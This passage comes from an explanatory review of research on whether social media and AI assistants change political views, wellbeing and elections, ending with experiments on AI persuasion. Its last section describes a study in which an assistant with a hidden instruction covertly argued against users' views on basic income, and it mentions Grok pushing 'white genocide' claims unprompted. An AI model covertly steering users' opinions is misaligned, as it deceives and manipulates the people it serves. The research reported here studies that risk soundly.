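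Sunstein predicted what people would see and how it would affect them. Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested both predictions in a series of studies around the 2020 US election. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. Most of what people saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, though political information and news made up only a small part of it. Sunstein was therefore largely right about what people would see.

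In an experiment with 23,377 participants, the team then cut like-minded content in the feeds of randomly chosen users by about a third for three months. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including affective polarization, how extreme people's positions were and whether they believed false claims.

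Another of the studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), replaced the algorithm's ordering with a newest-first feed, also for three months. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes stayed the same. Attitudes also stayed the same among people whose feeds left out reshared posts, a result Andrew Guess discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

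Meta's involvement drew criticism. The academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but Meta controlled the platform. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the company had made emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce misinformation. The comparison group, which used the ordinary algorithm, may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

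### Does the internet drive polarization?

A broader claim is that the internet as a whole explains why Americans have become so hostile to the other party. If it were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the young, who used the internet most. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this in 2017 by combining eight measures of polarization from the American National Election Studies into an index covering 1996 to 2012. The index and seven of the eight measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39.

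This is good evidence that being online was not the main cause, but weaker evidence about indirect effects. A retired person with no Facebook account may still watch television hosts who are angry about something on Twitter.

### Paying people to quit

Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,900 Facebook users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, felt slightly better (by 0.09 standard deviations) and knew less about the news. Their positions on political issues moved closer together, by 0.10 standard deviations, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

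The Meta collaboration repeated this on a larger scale in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 each to stay off for one week so that everyone experienced quitting.

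The fall in ideological polarization did not reappear, and the margins of error ruled out an effect larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD on both platforms, but this was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Quitting Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 SD, mostly because people posted about politics and signed petitions less, but did not change voter turnout.

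People who quit Facebook became worse at recognising real news events. They may also have become less likely to believe false stories, but that result was not statistically significant. Facebook may therefore both inform people, as some hoped, and misinform them, as others feared.

Deactivating Facebook or Instagram slightly improved people's emotional state. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, reported improvements of 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

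### Changing the feed on X

Researchers have since run three experiments that did not need a platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and used a language model to flag political posts with at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more flagged posts to other participants' feeds.

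The 1,256 participants were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Seeing less of this material made them 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on the feeling thermometer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025, and the researchers said the effects were about as large as three years of change in national polarization.

That comparison is easy to misread because national polarization has grown slowly, by about 0.6 degrees a year, so any visible effect in an experiment will look like several years of change. The researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended. By then, the effects on anger and sadness that were clear while people were scrolling had disappeared, and no one knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

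Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithm before, so the experiment tested both turning it off and turning it on. Turning it off did not change users' politics, but those who turned it on became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

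The researchers think the accounts people followed explain the lopsided results. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts. Other users who turned the algorithm off kept seeing the accounts they already followed. This would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched off the algorithm on Facebook. But the users who turned the algorithm on and those who turned it off had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have been different sorts of people.

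Piccardi's experiment lasted ten days, with a week of altered feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran one for six months around the 2024 election on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts that both parties might like or adding news from reliable sources. Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or attitudes to political violence.

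The press and the papers' own titles can make these studies seem contradictory, but on affective polarization their numbers are close.

| What changed | How long | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Quitting Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | −0.031 SD, not significant |
| Quitting Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | −0.030 SD, not significant |
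| Five redesigned feeds on three platforms, 2024–25 | 6 months | −0.027 SD, significant |
| Turning X's algorithm on or off, 2023 | 7 weeks | about 0 |
| Less hostile political content on X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party, significant |

Allcott and colleagues described their estimate of 0.031 as close to zero, while Stray and colleagues described their estimate of 0.027 as a reduction. They used different indexes and statistical rules, but both results could support the prediction that social media has a small polarizing effect. Neither gives much support to predictions of a large effect, though the experiments on X show that what an algorithm promotes can matter.

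### Teenagers' wellbeing

The psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* in 2017 whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that the move to a childhood lived on phones in the early 2010s had caused an epidemic of mental illness. The share of American high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness did rise, from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, according to the government's survey of young people, but the cause is disputed.

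In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge replied that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is larger for girls who use social media heavily. But unhappy girls may turn to social media more, so a larger correlation wouldn't show that social media harms them.

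Experiments haven't settled the question either. Christopher Ferguson pooled their results in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the average included studies in which people quit social media for a day, which may measure little more than withdrawal. They also argued that studies lasting several weeks tended to find benefits. The large deactivation experiments recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

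Perhaps the best evidence for Haidt's view comes from college students. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that already had it and colleges that didn't. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they estimated that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is similar to the gain Allcott found from quitting in 2018, and much too small to account for the whole rise in sadness among girls. Still, students in 2005 didn't have the smartphones and algorithmic feeds that teenagers had in 2015, so the dispute remains open.

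### Could slow effects have escaped the experiments?

One response to the small and null results is that these experiments couldn't have found the effect people feared, because those who quit for a few weeks had already used Facebook for years and still lived among its users. Allcott and colleagues make this point about their own study, noting that removing Facebook altogether could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover.

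If duration were the problem, longer experiments should find larger effects, but the six-month study's effect was no bigger than that of quitting for six weeks. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, and they suspect that they measured the effect after users had adjusted. However, their extension worked only on desktop computers, not phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, compared with 16,823 at the start. They expect that a platform that adopted such a feed for everyone would reduce polarization more, because people who write posts would adapt to it, which is plausible but which the experiment couldn't test.

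Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, the increase between 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and 2020 would total about 0.29 SD. Quitting Facebook reversed about a tenth of that increase, or a fifth at the upper end of the margin of error. Facebook could still have caused the rest indirectly, but polarization had been growing for 28 years before the public could join.

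To detect society-wide effects, researchers have to compare whole societies, or at least whole towns and campuses. The VK study did this and found an effect on protest, and the college study did it and found an effect on mental health. So the objection is right that such effects exist and that experiments on individuals can miss them.

Wider comparisons don't support the prediction about polarization, though. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later tracked affective polarization in 12 rich democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, although the internet spread through all of them. The comparison can't rule out that social media might worsen polarization in countries whose politics are already bitter, but that is a narrower claim than the one most people made.

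It is fair to say that the prediction of a filter bubble on Google failed. That prediction was about what people see, not about slow changes in what they think. It is also fair to say that the claim that the internet is the main reason for rising polarization failed. "Failed" would be too strong for the idea that social media adds a little hostility or makes some teenagers unhappy.

### Three mistakes that recur

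Many forecasters treated exposure to a message as evidence that it had influenced people. Facebook told the US Congress in 2017 that up to 126 million Americans might have seen posts from a Russian propaganda operation, and many commentators took the figure as a measure of influence on the 2016 election. Gregory Eady and colleagues later surveyed Twitter users and matched their answers with what they had seen from the same operation. They reported in 2023 that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that most of it went to people who were already strong Republicans, whose views the posts could do little to change. They found no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

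Other forecasters took an effect from the laboratory and multiplied it by the population. Epstein's calculation about elections is the clearest case, but the same mistake is easy to make with any survey experiment. Real elections have an opposing campaign, and a company that biased its search results would risk someone noticing, a risk that doesn't exist with a mock search engine.

Forecasters easily forget that people choose what to use. Those who predicted that open information would transform closed societies assumed that people there already wanted it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Chinese university students free tools to get around state censorship and followed them for 18 months. About half never activated the tools, and few of those who did looked for banned news until the researchers paid them to read some.

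Selection also affects the studies that test such predictions. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 deactivation experiment, and 19,857 were in the main sample. They were more liberal and more interested in politics than Facebook users overall. The researchers could adjust for those differences, but not for whatever makes a person willing to give up Facebook for $150.

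## What has been forecast about language models so far?

The most careful forecasts of how language models will affect society can't be checked until 2030 or later. Those that can already be checked are less careful, and include warnings about the 2024 and 2026 elections and a detailed story about the years up to 2026 that a forecaster wrote in 2021. Most of these overestimated social change, while most forecasts of the technology underestimated its progress.

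### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of what 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public expect from AI. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. No expert group is made up of people who study wellbeing, prejudice or hostility between political parties, though the 2020 tournaments suggest that adding such people might not have helped much.

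For many questions, panelists give a range of outcomes with probabilities and explain their reasoning in writing. Different kinds of expert give much the same answers. When the institute compared these groups in pairs, 32 of 408 differences were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce.

The Forecasting Research Institute resolves many of its questions by a published number, such as Gallup's figure for life satisfaction or the FBI's for losses from cybercrime, and it applies its rules literally. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and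 Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

### What the panel expects for society

| Question | Starting point | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use AI for companionship or similar purposes at least once a day | 6% in 2025 | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% in late 2024 | 18% in 2030 |
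| World average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 5.44 in 2025 | about 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040, even with rapid AI progress |
| Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | 2 in 2026 | 25% chance of four or more by 2040 if AI progress is rapid |

The companionship question covers anyone who reports using AI daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. This definition is broad, so a survey with narrower wording could make a forecast of 15% look much too high. Pew's figures were only 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support, even though they include occasional users.

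The forecast also covers only use. If 15% of adults do talk to an AI companion every day in 2030, they may be lonelier or less lonely than they would have been without it. The panel has forecast only the direction of AI's effect on relationships. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. There is no agreed measure of how well people form such relationships, so this forecast is about as hard to score as Pew's question about AI's impact on society.

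Forecasts of life satisfaction are much easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 that asked for forecasts of the world's average on Gallup's ladder under different speeds of AI progress. The average was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances, and none exceeds 6.1.

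If progress is rapid, the same panel's median expert forecasts economic growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. So the panel expects people to become much richer and live longer, but to rate their lives about the same.

Panelists gave two kinds of reason for this forecast. Some pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation hardly moved the global score. If almost nothing moves the ladder score, an unchanged score in 2040 will be weak evidence of whether AI made life better. Others expected both gains and losses, with the new wealth going to a minority and many people losing a sense of purpose. In that case, an unchanged average could hide large changes within countries.

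On this question, the panel's forecast can be only slightly more or less accurate than a forecast of no change. If the score in 2040 is 5.50, the panel's forecast of 5.55 will be off by 0.05, and a forecast of no change since 2025 will be off by 0.06.

The panel also estimated how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up chatbots for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Some panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would pull up the average. These figures can be consistent with the forecast for life satisfaction, since researchers also had to pay people to quit Facebook, and those who quit felt slightly better.

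### The disputed question

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

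In November 2025, readers objected that no scenario would come true exactly, so the report should have said that panelists were judging which one would match reality best. A more serious objection was that the panelists hadn't given probabilities, because the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030.

Two panelists can expect the same vote share for an answer but give it different chances of winning. Suppose one is sure that exactly 20% of the panel will choose "rapid", while the other thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will choose it and an 80% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote share of 20%, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning and the second gives it a 20% chance.

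The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to call the rapid scenario the closest match. The original question made sense because no official statistic records which kind of AI progress has taken place, so the panel's vote can serve as the measurement. But the 23% can't be used as the chance of rapid progress in forecasts that are conditional on it.

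### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, became widely available. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects predictions from the time, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. Less than six weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election* (Sanders and Schneier,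 2024) warned that AI in political ads could have severe consequences.

Some of the feared incidents occurred. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary, and Donald Trump shared an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

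Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted large effects did not happen, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. Their main explanation is that persuading voters is hard with any tool. A 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates.

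Even a persuasive fake has to reach voters, and it competes for attention with everything else online. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle. Voters then have to believe the fake, and it has to outweigh party loyalties that many of them formed early in life.

The prediction that AI would wreck the 2024 elections failed. A milder prediction, that AI would shift some votes, is harder to judge because the people who made it rarely said how many votes, and no country held the same election without AI for comparison. Simon and several colleagues deserve some credit for publishing their sceptical view in 2023, before most of the elections.

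### The 2026 midterms

Some researchers thought the warnings were only premature. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that the catastrophe many feared had not come in 2024, but warned against treating that as a sign of stability. In May 2026, elections expert Thessalia Merivaki told the Southern Maryland Chronicle (*Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI*) that people were likely to use AI to confuse voters, particularly close to election day.

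In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Sanders and Schneier predicted that one side would do most of the AI campaigning and that Republicans were best placed to do so. They said this could give that side a systematic advantage if AI delivered even part of the promised improvement in persuasion and strategy.

The first part of the forecast was right. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck reports that this was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads then. The midterms were therefore the first serious test of AI advertising.

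There is no sign of the advantage. Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Texas Senate race. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Talarico might have won by more if nobody had made fakes of him.

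Harvard's Ash Center, which studies democracy, looked for cases of harm. Kotran, who had warned that deepfakes could cause a cascade of crises, quotes its field report as finding that, as of late October, there was no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters. This is evidence against the stronger warnings, but Merivaki was most worried about the days just before the vote, which the finding doesn't cover.

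Most of these warnings were about content that campaigns and propagandists push at voters. Assistants could also influence voters who come to them with questions, but few voters used them this way. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 8% of US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in his collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of those were requests for facts, such as the date of an election. Requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for, were much rarer.

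An 8% share limits the direct effect assistants could have had. Even if they had changed the votes of one in twenty of those people, which would be remarkable, they would have changed the votes of 0.4% of adults. That could decide a very close race, but it would be too small to notice in national results.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that told the story of AI year by year. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI. Collier (2026) interviewed him about how accurate the earlier essay had been in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

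Kokotajlo's essay was right about much of the technology. He predicted that chatbot companies would earn enough in 2023 to recoup training costs of over $100 million. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer, in groups that check one another's output, which is close to how today's AI agents operate. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He made mistakes about hardware, such as expecting the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

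The essay's predictions about politics were much less accurate. It predicted that between 2024 and 2026 there would be a vast increase in AI propaganda, highly partisan AIs that created filter bubbles, and far more AI-enabled censorship. It also predicted that by 2026, Western liberals and conservatives would be using completely separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that his propaganda prediction was basically wrong, since there was less of it than he had feared, and that the prediction about separate technology had failed. People did split to some degree between X and its rival Bluesky, but many on the left stayed on X, and neither he nor Collier thought AI had driven the split.

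The failure came largely from an assumption about technology companies. Kokotajlo thought that in 2021 many of them were openly on the left and used their moderation decisions to influence debate. He expected them to use AI to do more of this, and conservatives to respond by building their own platforms. Instead, many firms became more neutral and some backed Trump. Someone with complete knowledge of the AI models of 2026 could still have made this mistake.

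Collier also suggested a technical reason. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many political questions, and developers seem to find it hard to make them partisan. Kokotajlo agreed this was plausible, but replied that a company trying to influence its users would slant the model very slightly, and outsiders might not notice.

He also said he was hugely uncertain about the scale of AI propaganda, which might be negligible or as big as he had predicted without anyone realising. The essay doesn't specify how to measure propaganda, so even he can't fully score the forecast. He said he never expected every detail to come true, and he thinks such stories complement ordinary forecasts by making people work out whether each step is plausible.

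### A prediction of small effects

Simon and Altay explained why large effects had not appeared by 2024. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science preprint from May 2026, applies similar reasoning to the future. It predicts that AI is more likely to reinforce how people get and respond to political information than to transform it. It expects most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and public opinion to remain difficult to change durably and at scale.

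The argument is that a shortage of messages wasn't holding persuaders back very much, so AI won't help them much by producing more. If the obstacles are that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely change their views for long, the extra messages will mostly reach people who were already interested or already agreed.

The midterms fit this prediction, since production of AI ads rose sharply and nobody could find much effect. But a prediction of small effects will nearly always fit an election in which nobody ran an experiment. The prediction needs a number before anyone can check it. For example, 13% of US adults got news from a chatbot in early 2026, according to Pew, and a forecaster who believes the argument could predict that the share will still be under 25% in 2030. Scoring the claim about opinion would also require numbers for "durably" and "at scale".

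The preprint does predict larger effects in two cases. AI makes it much cheaper to monitor people and produce content, which helps governments and groups that previously lacked the staff to do either. And where a state controls the development of AI, it can build its preferred account of events into the models. Studying an American election would not test either claim. Similarly, the LEAP experts who expected more authoritarian states by 2040 argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship.

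### Capability forecasts were too slow

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too cautious. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In LEAP's early surveys, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected models to master that test by the end of 2030.

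LEAP's median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The experts had expected a solution to take longer, though this doesn't show that their 60% forecast was wrong. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year to 2040, their forecast implies a chance of about 6% a year, and about 7% by September 2026.

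In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours.

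Panelists have started to raise their forecasts for AI. The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89.

This matters more for social forecasts that are more sensitive to AI progress. The panel expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Someone who moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise their forecast by nearly $5 billion. The same change would hardly affect their forecast of life satisfaction, because the panel expects about the same score in both scenarios.

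Forecasts of how many people will use assistants could be too low or too high. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but there are more than a billion. OpenAI seems to have overestimated its own growth, even though models were improving faster than most forecasters expected.

Todd's review is not good evidence that AI's influence on politics will also exceed expectations. Kokotajlo was right about much of the technology but greatly overestimated how much propaganda there would be. By 2026 campaigns had the cheap, convincing fakes that people had worried about in 2024, but the predicted damage had not appeared.

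Faster progress is a bigger problem for the prediction that language models will have small effects. Much of the evidence for that prediction comes from ads, leaflets and canvassers, which reach voters briefly and can't answer their objections. An assistant can answer objections, and many people consult one every day. If a conversation with a capable model persuades people in a way that an ad doesn't, the older evidence may be a poor guide to how much language models will change attitudes.

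## How far do assistants change political opinions?

A single conversation with a language model can shift political opinions more than an advertisement usually does, at least for the first few minutes afterward. Its effect outside experiments depends on how often people have such conversations, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

### Single conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three survey experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The 76,977 participants, recruited through Prolific, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to push them toward a particular view, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns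 and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

These conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. This is the average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 40 to 49 still disagrees with the statement, but less firmly.

Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word argument by the same model, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

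People's views on policy are easier to change than their choice between two famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump model moved 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. The US shifts may have been smaller because Americans had known Trump for years. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

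Even the American shifts were larger than those video advertisements typically produce. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to real political environments (Nature Asia, 2025).

Hackenburg also led a later study of behaviour, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which models tried to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim. A comparison group chatted about subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations changed what people did as well as what they said they thought, but participants still took part because researchers paid them.

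### What made the models persuasive

Many people have worried that AI would tailor its arguments to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, such as giving the model the participant's own explanation of their view. Personalization increased the average change in opinion by 0.43 points.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training would add an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, were 3.5 points apart. They differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds to people.

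The researchers also did their own persuasion training, using a method that a group without much money could copy. They built a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

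The most effective tactic was to supply a lot of facts. The models received one of eight instructions, and the instruction to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a plain "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

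The extra claims were less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

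The false claims may not be what persuades people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the *Science* team told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. A comparison across all the experiment's conditions gives better support: among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade people more.

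### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. People noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be subtler. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler attempt. Kalla had also co-written an analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising have almost no effect on how Americans vote in general elections.

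The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined the study. Participants used an assistant that the team had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already had another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it.

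For the first four weeks, participants used an unmodified assistant for small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction and the other 1,738 continued with the ordinary one. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

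The instruction concerned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The assistant argued against each participant's view, whether they supported or opposed the idea. When a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was to work in one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was not to mention the subject.

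The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into everyday questions about money and work.

The researchers had picked 632 of the people with the ordinary assistant to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey, much like the conversations in the earlier survey experiments. About 510 of them took the survey and had that conversation. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn.

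| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, if it were a ballot proposal | 1 percentage point, not significant | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

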